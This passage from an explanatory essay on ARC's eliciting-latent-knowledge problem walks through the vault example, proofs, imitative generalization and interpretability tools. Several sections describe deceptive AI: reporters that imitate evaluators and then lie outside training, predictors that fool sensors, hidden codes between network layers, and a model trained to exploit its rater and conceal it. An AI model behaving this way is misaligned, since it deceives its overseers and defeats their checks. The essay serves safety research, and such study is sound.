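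The vault's owners can't use something like Lean to check that the diamond is safe. If they could, they would let the AI plan however it liked and require a proof that the diamond would stay on its pedestal. But "the diamond is in the room" is a claim about a particular object in a particular building, which no set of axioms settles.

The owners could write a mathematical model of the vault and ask for a proof that, in the model, the diamond never leaves. A computer could check the proof, but the owners would have to check that the model was accurate, just as the committee had to check that OpenAI's theorem was about Yang–Mills theory. The owners' task would be harder because they would have to compare their model with a physical building, while the committee could compare one set of definitions with another. If the model assumed that memory chips keep what is written on them, the proof would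 not rule out the transistor attack, and it would still be valid after someone used that attack to steal the diamond.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters for their own subject. In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He had signed it with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a good sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. They fear that producing true statements faster and faster will leave no time for that work.

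The mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and that expertise is always selective. He sees building on machine proofs that a computer has checked as a natural extension of this. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but thinks universities and journals have long rewarded the number of results instead.

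Nguyen's argument is strong for mathematics, where a certificate can replace understanding. It doesn't apply to the vault, because an owner who accepted the AI's conclusions without understanding them would have no certificate and would be taking the AI's word.

An AI could also write the explanations itself, which would take people much less work. When OpenAI released ten earlier results around the start of August, it included a document in which the model reconstructed how each proof came together, as Willison (2026) describes. Such an account might be a good lesson for a mathematician, who can test every idea in it against the proof. But the Lean proof can't show whether the model really found the proof that way, because that depends on the model's own thinking. To find that out, we need an honest reporter, which is what the vault's owners were trying to build.

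### Where the work piles up

Mathematics is unusual in having proof checkers, so a broader survey of scientists helps to show what happens in other fields. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain on behalf of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, they estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day.

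About 41% of them also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

These are people's impressions of their own work, and a larger backlog isn't always bad, since a scientist with more good ideas to choose from may test better ones. But the survey suggests a problem for the strategy of doing science with AI help. After the assistants propose ways to fool the vault's sensors, someone would have to test those ideas, for example on real memory chips, and explain the results to the people who label the cases. If testing and explaining don't speed up as much as proposing ideas, much of the time saved will be lost.

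The scientists in the survey used AI mainly as a tool for their own research. They weren't trying to catch up with a particular model, so we can't infer from the survey how much of a predictor's knowledge people would have learned by the end of its training.

### Whether people learn while AI helps them

The strategy also assumes that people will learn from their AI assistants. Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI give mixed results, which depend largely on how the AI is designed.

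Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied almost a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI. Those who used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers solved 127% more. When all the students then took an exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot, and the hint group did about as well as those students.

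Adults can also learn less when they have an AI's help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. People who asked the assistant about ideas tended to learn more than people who let it write the code.

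An assistant built for teaching can do much better. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with an interactive class for 194 physics students at Harvard. Half the students used the tutor at home one week while the other half attended the class, and they swapped the next week. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, typically in less time.

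ARC's assistants would presumably be more like the tutor than the ordinary chatbot, since their job would be to explain. The tutor shows that AI can speed up teaching, which would reduce the time needed to keep people up to date with a predictor. In the Turkish study, the students with hints did far better while they had help, but on their own they were no better than the other students. If the vault's owners tested their labellers only with the assistants present, they could greatly overestimate how much the labellers had learned.

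That may not matter if the assistants are always available and always honest, because people would still produce correct labels. It matters more if people are supposed to notice when an assistant has missed something, since they would have to rely on their own knowledge.

All three experiments taught material that people already understood, so teachers knew which explanations worked and could write an exam with the right answers. At first, nobody could write such an exam for an idea found only in the predictor. Schut and colleagues partly solved this problem in chess by marking the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's moves. The predictor in the vault example produces only footage, so the vault's owners could use it to test whether people had learned to forecast what the camera would show, but not whether they could tell where the diamond was.

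## What the strategy offers when cost or the worst case is set aside

ARC's counterexample to AI-assisted science is that teaching people what the predictor knows may take far more computation than gradient descent took to find it. An owner with an unlimited budget could keep teaching them anyway. In ARC's online discussion of its report, one participant asked whether the problem was therefore already solved for anyone who didn't mind the expense. The participant suspected it wasn't, because few of the counterexamples that came to mind had much to do with how much computation was needed.

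### Science with an unlimited budget

The person who replied agreed, but only as a guess. They thought helping people understand more probably wouldn't succeed even then, at least not without a lot more work, although the failures would be less obvious and the counterexamples would "get weirder".

The owners will always have a finite set of labelled cases, and nobody has a scheme for collecting the right ones. Spending more money can make each label more reliable, but the reporter still has to answer questions about plans outside the set. The owners also couldn't count on correcting its mistakes as they went along, because they would have no reason to check when it wrongly reports that the diamond is safe.

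People might also never finish the science, however long they spent. The respondent described this using HCH, an idealized form of amplification in which a person can give sub-questions to copies of themselves, who can divide them further among more copies, without limit. It isn't clear that such a tree of people would ever work out everything a predictor could learn. A guarantee that it would is close to what the owners originally wanted, so the strategy partly leaves the problem for the people and their assistants to solve.

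The owners would also need a way to tell whether the science was complete, and accurate forecasts of the footage wouldn't show that people knew where the diamond was.

The oddest worry is that, in a tree with billions of copies, some line of reasoning might start to pursue a goal of its own, for example by producing arguments that persuade each reader to pass them on. If it spread, the tree's answers would serve that goal. The respondent expected this kind of reasoning to take over eventually even if HCH otherwise worked well, and didn't know how to prevent it without some form of competitiveness. Presumably an honest process can't control reasoning that emerges inside it and runs much faster.

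The respondent called these objections a bit of a mess and asked for crisper ones. None of them is a worked-out case like the transistor attack. A member of ARC also said that the science-based strategies feel as if they work with enough computation, which was one reason the report put so much emphasis on how much computation a strategy needs. ARC therefore has a clear argument that the strategy can need too much computation, but only suspects that it would fail however much were available.

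### Giving up capability instead

Another participant, posting as Jared Kaplan, asked for a strategy that ARC believed would work but had rejected because it made the AI much less capable. People could try to make such a strategy more efficient, and if nobody had one, it might be worth looking for one.

The reply was that developers could train a model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will really happen, and could still use science and debate to improve those people's predictions. In the vault, the forecast for each plan would be the footage that well-informed people expected to see. If they didn't know about the transistor attack, the forecast would leave out its effects, so including the attack would not make a plan look better. The search could still choose a plan that led to a theft in a way nobody foresaw, but only by accident. With the original predictor, the search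 may choose such a plan because the tampering will make the footage look good.

This approach gives up everything the predictor could have learned that people don't know. A hurricane model built this way would predict the official forecast rather than the storm, so it would lose the advantage that the best networks now have over forecasters. The vault would reliably stop only the thefts that people and their assistants could have foreseen.

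Kaplan had wanted a more ambitious solution, one that might need enormously more resources as AI improved but would never limit what the AI could do. The respondent thought it was hard to tell a need for more resources from a limit on the AI. Debate and amplification might scale very far, because better assistants let people judge harder questions, but nobody knows when they would stop working. People might never discover some of the facts that gradient descent finds. ARC knew of no solution whose only drawback was the resources it needed, and the respondent guessed that anyone who found one would be most of the way to solving the whole problem. In the worst case, ARC doesn't expect a very slow solution to be much easier to find than a fast one.

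### Perfect labels

Suppose the science goes well enough that people label every training case correctly. According to an answer to the online question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC hopes to train AI to take actions that people like. If the overseers knew everything the model knew, this would just be reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly.

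But the overseers would have to know as much as the model whenever people relied on it, not only during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on a model's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if every piece of feedback is correct. They define the evaluator as whatever marks the answers, so the result also covers a person with AI assistants or a whole debate.

Let *Y* be whether the diamond is in the room, *E* the assisted operator's verdict, and *D* the reporter's answer. The reporter might learn to pursue either of two goals:

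- *U* gives one point if *D* is the most probable value of *Y*, given what the reporter observes, and otherwise nothing.
- *V* gives one point if *D* matches *E*, and otherwise nothing.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. The operator makes no mistakes in training, so the answers that score best under *U* also score best under *V*.
2. In some situation outside training, the operator would be wrong. If the diamond is gone and the operator would say it is there, *U* rewards "no" and *V* rewards "yes".
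3. A reporter that pursues *V* everywhere therefore gives perfect answers in training and a dishonest one later.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between reporters that do equally well in training, so it may produce this one.

In step 4, "may" means only that the developers can't rule it out. Real training isn't indifferent, because gradient descent finds some solutions more readily than others, and that tendency could favour the honest reporter or the imitator. A strategy that isn't indifferent may still not favour honest reporters. Friedl and colleagues give the example of one that keeps training until a model reaches a required level of ability, which would separate capable reporters from less capable ones but not honest reporters from equally capable imitators.

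They also assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its picture of the world, so no answer is harder to compute than another. This excludes the possibility that honest translation might take less computation than imitation, in which case penalising computation could favour honesty without changing the labels.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and the people share the same variables. Dropping this assumption seems unlikely to help the owners. As Friedl and colleagues point out, it isn't obvious what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world.

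Mistakes in the labels matter more when the reporter can predict them. If an operator mislabels 5% of cases at random, the reporter's best guess at each label is still the truth, so honest answers still score best. If the operator instead mislabels cases whenever a particular heater has run overnight, a capable reporter can learn the pattern and score higher by repeating the mistake. Assistants who looked for patterns in people's errors might therefore do more good than assistants who caught the same number of random errors.

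Friedl and colleagues also show, more encouragingly, that if an agent receives enough information to settle a question and performs close enough to the best possible level, it will assign the true answer a probability above one half. Its honest answer is then the true one, so developers can reward honesty by rewarding truth, without reading the agent's beliefs. Without enough information, an honest answer may not be true. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes honestly make a wrong call, however good the referee is.

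A vault owner with unlimited money could escape the theorem by having people judge every plan directly, as long as they always understood as much as the predictor. But this would also take time, and there may be only minutes to stop a thief.

### Making the predictor use human concepts

Owners who can accept some extra cost might change the predictor. A participant in the ARC discussion suggested scoring it partly on how easily people could study its internal workings. A network with parts that corresponded to diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher than one whose parts matched nothing familiar.

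Much depends on how the owners calculate that score. If they reward a network for containing things that people find interesting, training could produce parts that look interesting but have little to do with the forecasts. ARC had no good definition that would tie the interesting parts to the forecasts. One respondent thought the proposal might work if researchers became skilled enough at reading networks, but then most of the achievement would be learning to read them.

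ARC again objected mainly to the loss of efficiency. The most efficient way to make forecasts might use concepts that people can't follow, and an unrestricted predictor would then outcompete one limited to human concepts. The participant replied that ARC's other ideas also reduce efficiency, because they push the reporter away from fast, simple imitation and toward slower, more complex honesty.

The reporter is a much smaller part of the system than the predictor. ARC hopes that training it will take perhaps 10% as much computation as training the predictor. If the predictor took 100 units and making the reporter honest doubled the reporter's share from 10 to 20, the total would rise from 110 to 120. If restricting the predictor to human concepts instead increased its computation by half, the total would be 160. And if no amount of extra training made up for the concepts the predictor had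 lost, its forecasts would remain worse. For ARC, then, a competitive proposal mostly has to leave the predictor's training unchanged.

The figures of 10% and 20% are hopes, and nobody knows how much accuracy a model restricted to human concepts would lose. The person who replied conceded that the restriction might work in practice if the loss were small and developers agreed not to build the riskier version.

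Kaplan suggested replacing some of a network's internal values with ordinary language, so that certain layers could pass on only words. People would check that the sentences were relevant and easy to understand, and would train AI to do this checking on a larger scale. Less capable models could paraphrase the sentences between layers, which would make it hard to hide a code in the wording. Kaplan expected a big loss of efficiency, but thought it might be much smaller for extremely capable systems than for the models of the time.

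According to the reply, the safety of such a network would depend on what people trained it to do. If they trained each part to carry out a procedure they understood, the network would be fairly safe but have roughly the same limits as debate and amplification. If they trained the whole network to produce good outcomes, every sentence could make sense while nobody understood why the sentences led to those outcomes. For example, one layer might output "the lobby is quiet" and the next "the footage will show the diamond". Both could be true without anyone knowing why the second followed from the first.

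The respondent preferred to start with procedures people understand and carefully add small parts they don't. Starting with an opaque system and adding controls, such as paraphrasing, seemed much more dangerous to the respondent.

### Relying on weaker systems

Christiano and colleagues say that people who are optimistic about alignment in practice seem to believe one of two things. Some expect honest reporting to turn out to be easy, even for extremely intelligent AI. Others expect problems only with superintelligent AI, and hope to manage without it for a while. This second group would train weaker systems with methods such as debate, use interpretability to reduce the risk of hidden goals, and have those systems help solve alignment.

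AI-assisted science suits the second plan fairly well, because people would have to learn only what a weaker predictor could know.

However, the owners would need to know that their AI was still weak enough, and its abilities might be uneven. It could be a poor planner in general and still understand memory chips better than any engineer. The owners might also get little warning before it became too capable for their methods, which is the fear behind ARC's worst-case standard. Christiano and colleagues think research on the worst case would help here too, by showing how far to trust debate and similar methods. In particular, it could show when it is unsafe to train an AI purely on the result of a subtask, without understanding how the AI produces that result.

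The weaker systems also have to be capable enough to help. Baig and colleagues' test of judgement about safety research suggests that this may take some time, since the best model agreed with experienced researchers much less often than the researchers would probably have agreed with each other. If judging research requires more ability than finding undetectable attacks, the owners may never have an AI that is both safe and useful enough for this plan.

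Christiano and colleagues had met nobody who was content to leave the problem unsolved forever. They imagine AI systems building a factory so complicated that people can't tell whether it is making tiny drones to kill everyone. People would then have to trust the AI anyway, or forever add sensors to keep up with it.

### Agreeing to go more slowly

Cost matters so much because a competitor can skip the expensive work. Developers could reduce this competitive pressure by agreeing on how quickly to proceed. For example, they might agree to cap their models' capabilities and let a company exceed the cap only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

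If every developer had to stop at the same limit, the vault's owners could use the time to elicit their predictor's latent knowledge, and no competitor could gain by skipping that work. A method that required too many resources under competition might then be practical.

The agreement would need a measure of capability, such as perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. But this would not be enough to determine when developers could safely move on, because people could understand one model far better than another that predicts equally well. The owners would also need to measure the gap between what the model knew and what people had learned from it, which is much harder because the model's knowledge is latent.

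### Using methods that can fail

ARC thinks some methods may be useful in practice even though they have counterexamples. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues wrote that even some of the simplest approaches were largely unexplored and would probably play a part in any practical attempt. Their best guess at a practical approach would use many of the ideas in their report, including several of the penalties on bad reporters that the breaker had defeated individually. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, so developers may have to manage without one.

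For the vault's owners, this means using the strategy as far as their budget allows. Each improvement in the labels rules out some bad reporters, and a penalty on computation might remove others that still match every label. The remaining reporter could still be dishonest, but only if it matched the improved labels and also did well under the penalty.

Christiano and colleagues add that developers who clearly understand where a method could fail know what to measure. For example, once the assistants had explained the transistor attack, the owners could leave every case of it out of the training set, train a reporter on the rest, and then stage the attack. If the predictor correctly forecast the false footage and the reporter still reported that the diamond was safe, the owners would know the reporter was bad before a thief could exploit it.

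## Having people adopt the model's own picture of the world

If gradient descent learns some things far more efficiently than science does, people could use it to search for the addition to human knowledge that most improves their predictions. They would then adopt that addition instead of discovering and explaining each new idea themselves. This is the second strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider for raising human understanding. It relies on imitative generalization, which Christiano originally called "learning the prior" and Barnes later explained more simply. Barnes described it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, because several of its parts remain open questions.

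### Searching for knowledge that helps people predict

Suppose people have a set *D* of past questions *xᵢ* paired with their known answers *yᵢ*. They also have new questions without answers, which may differ from the old ones in important ways. An ordinary network trained on *D* would answer the new questions using whatever way of generalizing its training happened to produce.

Imitative generalization introduces a body of knowledge, *z*, which could be anything from a few pages of notes to a library. It needs two kinds of human judgement about *z*:

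- *P*ₕ(*z*), the human prior, is how probable people think *z* is before they look at the data.
- *P*ₕ(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*), the human likelihood, is the probability people would give to the answer *yᵢ* to question *xᵢ* if they took *z* to be true.

The score of *z* is

*S*(*z*) = log *P*ₕ(*z*) + Σ log *P*ₕ(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*),

where Σ adds up the terms for every case in *D*. This formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the cases are independent, the probability of *z* given the data is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood of each answer, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The *z* with the highest score, *ẑ*, is therefore the one people would find most probable if they could study all of *D* and draw the right conclusions. They can't do that when *D* contains millions of cases, so a machine does the searching. The procedure has four steps:

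1. People compare candidate versions of *z* and say which is more plausible. They also judge how plausible an answer is if a given *z* is true. Two models learn to imitate these judgements, so the search doesn't have to wait for a person each time.
2. A search looks for the *z* with the highest score.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of *z*, people judge some of them, and the developers retrain the two models on those judgements.
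4. People use *ẑ* to answer a random sample of the new questions. A third model learns to imitate their answers and handles the remaining questions.

Each model only has to imitate people on the kind of case it trained on. People using *ẑ* handle the step from old cases to new ones, where networks often go wrong. Developers can also have a person check any of the third model's answers, so Barnes thinks the main remaining worry would be a model that misbehaves only rarely or at random.

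In imitative generalization, *z* scores well only if people who rely on it predict well. A simpler method would train a network to explain each prediction and penalize explanations that sound suspicious, but Barnes objects that nothing would make the explanation match the reasoning behind the prediction.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with a task in which people label photos of dogs by breed. Every husky in *D* happens to be standing on snow, but some of the huskies in the new photos are on grass. The people know what dogs are, but not what each breed looks like. Two candidates for *z* are:

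- Snow rule: if the bottom half of the photo is mostly white, the dog is a husky.
- Wolf rule: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose *D* has 20 photos, ten of huskies on snow and ten of other dogs on grass. Someone who follows either rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each photo, so both rules have a log-likelihood of 20 × log 0.9, or about −2.1. But before they see any data, people think the wolf rule is 100 times as probable as the snow rule.

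| | Snow rule | Wolf rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human prior | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Log prior | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Log-likelihood of the 20 photos | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Score | −11.3 | −6.7 |
| Probability that a new photo of a wolf-like dog on grass shows a husky | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both rules fit the photos equally well, so people choose between them using their prior. They prefer the wolf rule even if they have never seen a husky, because they know that a breed's name refers to the dog and not the ground under it. They therefore label the husky on grass correctly. Training a network directly on *D* doesn't use this knowledge, so the network may instead learn to detect white pixels, which could be easier than detecting a wolf-like dog.

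The prior matters less when the data can distinguish between the rules. Suppose people had instead started out thinking the snow rule was 100 times as probable as the wolf rule. Each labelled photo of a husky on grass would favour the wolf rule by nine to one, so three would favour it by 729 to one and outweigh the mistaken prior.

In real life, someone would just give the labellers a guide to dog breeds. Imitative generalization is meant for subjects that have no guide and whose patterns are too numerous or complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

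### What the vault's owners would gain

In the vault example, each *xᵢ* is the action sequence and the footage from before the vault acts, and *yᵢ* is the footage afterwards. Each *z* is a change to the human Bayes net, such as a new variable for the condition that corrupts the camera's memory. The owners would search for the best change using about as much computation as it takes to train the unaligned benchmark. In the invented budget, the search would get 100 units, compared with 500 for teaching people the same things through science.

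To answer the cost counterexample, people could then use the improved net to stage and label the transistor attack. Those labels would rule out a reporter that reasoned within the best picture of the world science could reach on that budget.

The answer assumes that searching through knowledge people can use is about as efficient as ordinary gradient descent. Pitt and Valiant's theorem gives reason to doubt this, because it shows that requiring the solution in a particular form can make an easy learning problem very hard. Christiano and colleagues consider imitative generalization even more speculative than AI-assisted science and more likely to run into serious difficulties. In their counterexample, they set those difficulties aside and suppose that the best picture of the world has no variable for a diamond.

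Imitative generalization could also help with knowledge that debate and amplification struggle to capture because it depends on too many examples. For instance, it might take a million records to link a faint flicker to tampering. With debate alone, the assistants would have to go back through the records whenever the flicker came up, or people would have to decide whether to take the claim on trust. The search would go through the records once and store the link in *z*. Barnes thinks debate could match this only by including branches as large as the whole data set, which would take a ridiculous amount of computation.

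The lessons of a million records might fill far more pages than anyone could read, so an amplified human would have to use *z*. Assistants could find the relevant passages, or debate what to predict about a case if everything in *z* were true. If people couldn't use some piece of knowledge even with this help, it wouldn't improve their predictions, so the search wouldn't select for it. The owners would then be no better at labelling attacks that depended on it.

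### Judging a library as a whole

People may need only a few passages of *z* to answer one question, but the prior applies to all of it. One commenter on Barnes's explanation objected that people are really bad at assigning probabilities even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. The commenter had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a probability to many big claims together. Judging them one at a time wouldn't work, because they can interact in complicated ways.

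For example, *z* might contain these three claims:

- The chip's memory fails above 140 degrees.
- The chip was hotter than that last night.
- The chip's memory never failed last night.

Each claim is plausible alone, and any two could be true together, but all three can't be. A *z* with 10,000 claims contains about 167 billion groups of three.

Barnes replied that nobody has a better prior than the best one an amplified human can produce. If amplified humans decided that a neural network's prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it. They also wouldn't need to calculate the probability of the whole library, because the search only requires judging whether a change makes *z* more or less plausible. If the change is from 140 degrees to 120, people can compare the two versions without working out how probable the rest is. Scientists already rely on a prior when they prefer simple and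 elegant theories, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data.

Comparing versions would make the task much easier, but the assistants would still have to find every other claim that affects the comparison. Barnes wasn't sure how much of an obstacle this would be in practice.

Even the best available prior may not be good enough. The search selects for high scores among many candidates, so it may find a *z* that people overrate, just as a search for good-looking plans may find ones that fool the camera. Asking people about new versions of *z* during the search would correct a model that imitated them badly, but not the people's own mistakes.

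### Text or an annotated network

The simplest form for *z* is text. Christiano suggested a few pages of background material, including forecasting models, important assumptions and estimates of various quantities. People can read text, but it's hard to search through all possible long documents for the best one. Having people write hypotheses and training a model to produce more like them could narrow the search.

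Text also conveys some kinds of knowledge poorly. Explaining in words how to recognize a breed is probably much harder than showing someone examples, though diagrams might help. People who check photos for a list of written features may do worse than a network that has learned patterns nobody can put into words.

The other form Barnes considers is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. One note might be that neuron 327 indicates dog ears, and another that the final neuron indicates a husky. The search would adjust the network and the notes together. It could start from a network already trained on *D*, which would contain many useful features of dogs.

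People could use this network without understanding all of it. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photos. With text alone, that person would have to calculate where the edges were in each image, pixel by pixel. They could instead run an annotated network and read off whether it had detected floppy ears, a tail or a fluffy coat. Irving, who had helped propose debate, wrote in 2022 that *z* would probably end up as a network's weights.

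But the notes might be false. If a note called the network's snow detector a husky detector, people who trusted it would still label every photo in *D* correctly. The human prior is meant to guard against such notes, because people judge the notes and the network's structure together. Someone who saw that the "husky detector" responded to snow, and not to ears, tail or coat, would find the note implausible and give that *z* a low prior.

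A more thorough set of false notes could pass this check. If another note called the snow detector a "pale, fluffy coat detector", its connection to the husky detector would look sensible. People could expose the mistake by running the network on a picture of an empty snowy field, which has no coat in it. This test is easy to choose because people know what a coat is, but choosing one would be much harder if the note described something they had no concept of.

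Research on real networks shows why plausibility isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

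Common interpretability methods have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues explain that these methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives, as with the picture of the snowy field.

### Reading a network without running it

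Microscope AI, an idea associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, is another way to get knowledge out of a network. Developers train a network as usual, use interpretability tools to study what it has learned, and give that knowledge to people, who may have AI assistants. They never use the network to do the task. A deceptive network would then have no direct control over the vault, although it might still mislead the people studying it.

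The proposals differ mainly in order. Microscope AI first finds a good network and then tries to put its knowledge into a form people can understand, while imitative generalization searches directly among forms people can understand. Training the network first might be more efficient, as Lemos and colleagues judged it was for the law of gravitation, but extracting its knowledge would take resources beyond those used for training.

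OpenAI's Microscope was already a partial example of such a microscope when Barnes compared the two. It was a collection of pictures showing what each significant neuron and layer responded to in several image networks. Its builders learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart. Barnes thought it contained a great deal of usable knowledge, but was unsure whether it let people use everything the networks knew.

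Both proposals need the network's knowledge in a form that people can understand, which may not exist for every network. Irving pointed out that some of what a model has learned is statistical, and didn't see how to communicate it to people without simplifying. If the model acts on the full version, the owners' safety depends on how much the simplification leaves out. The owners could instead have the model act only on the simplified version, but they would need a way to ensure that it did.

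### How much of a network people can read

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these work together. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team was now concentrating on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving easier. A team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes.

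Others are more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers mistook ordinary, mostly fixable problems for a deep tangle of unrelated concepts. Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of one language model that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still not understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

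Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons were accurate enough to predict their behaviour. AI agents wrote the descriptions. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activity with values simulated from the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.

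Descriptions like these resemble the notes on a network that Barnes imagined, and a false note would do badly on both tests. However, random text is an easy comparison, because much of it has nothing to do with the neuron. The tests also concern individual neurons. To serve as *z*, the notes would have to let people predict the whole network's knowledge of the world, and small errors in many notes could add up.

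### Translating internal activity into text

A simpler aim is to describe what a model is representing at one moment, based on its activations, which are lists of numbers that it computes partway through its work. *LatentQA* (2026) describes a method for training a second model to answer open-ended questions about these activations. This second model is much like ARC's reporter and has the same main weakness, which is that researchers can train it only on cases where they have some way of knowing the answer.

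*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to train without those answers. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens, or word pieces. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original.

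They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the mean would score 0. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so a substantial part of the activation was missing from the text.

This score doesn't directly reward text that is true or even readable, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

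The descriptions still contain many false claims. The researchers could check claims about the text the model was reading, and they found a substantial error rate. It stayed about the same during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that appeared in descriptions from several nearby points in the text were also more likely to be true.

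Nobody can check a claim about a model's beliefs in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect a belief and looked for a corresponding change in the descriptions. When they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, the frequency with which the descriptions mentioned testing stayed the same or fell. This is evidence that the descriptions reflect the belief, but it doesn't show how strongly the model holds it.

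The hardest test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) came closest to eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits. An auditor that could read the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had created the motive. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

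The descriptions sometimes revealed knowledge that the model had been trained to conceal, even though nobody had supplied correct answers about it. But the auditor failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions of a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but not the motive behind them.

The verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. It writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to describe every point in a long transcript. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report progress on a less compute-intensive tool that reads individual concepts from a model's intermediate layers instead of writing full descriptions.

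Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The vault's owners would have good reason to reject a plan and investigate if the description mentioned a replica. The diamond might still be gone even if it didn't, because the text leaves out part of the activation.

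## When the adopted model has no place for human concepts

Imitative generalization searches for the picture of the world that best helps people predict. The vault's owners hope this picture will add what people need to know about transistors, for example, without changing what familiar concepts like "diamond" and "robber" mean. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best picture might instead have no variable for a diamond. People's prior favours familiar concepts, but over millions of cases even a small improvement in the forecasts could outweigh it.

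Someone who adopted this picture could correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond at noon, but they would find nothing in the picture that answers whether a diamond will actually be there. They could go back to their old picture and judge by the footage, but then they would label the case just as a human simulator would.

The search might also keep a variable's name but change its meaning, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. For instance, "diamond in the room" might come to mean "light reaches the camera in the pattern a diamond makes". The new variable could predict the footage better than the original, because it would also work when the diamond had been replaced by a convincing fake. A labeller who checked this variable after a thief had left a replica would find "yes" and confidently record a wrong answer.

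The owners might adopt new models only for narrow subjects, such as how memory chips fail. Christiano and colleagues note that this raises subtle questions about how such models fit together and how narrow they must be to be safe. They set the idea aside because, in the worst case, AI can quickly build broad and extremely useful models of the world that people can't understand.

### Atoms, social laws and tangles

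ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones, at least when the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model such as a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of ontology mismatch that could make this hard.

The AI's concepts may be lower-level than ours. People might think about solid objects and fluids while the AI's model is made up of atoms and empty space. In the vault example, the predictor would then have no variable for the diamond, only positions for an enormous number of carbon atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but don't think it's very likely, and they expect the translation to be relatively easy to pick out if an AI did have such a model.

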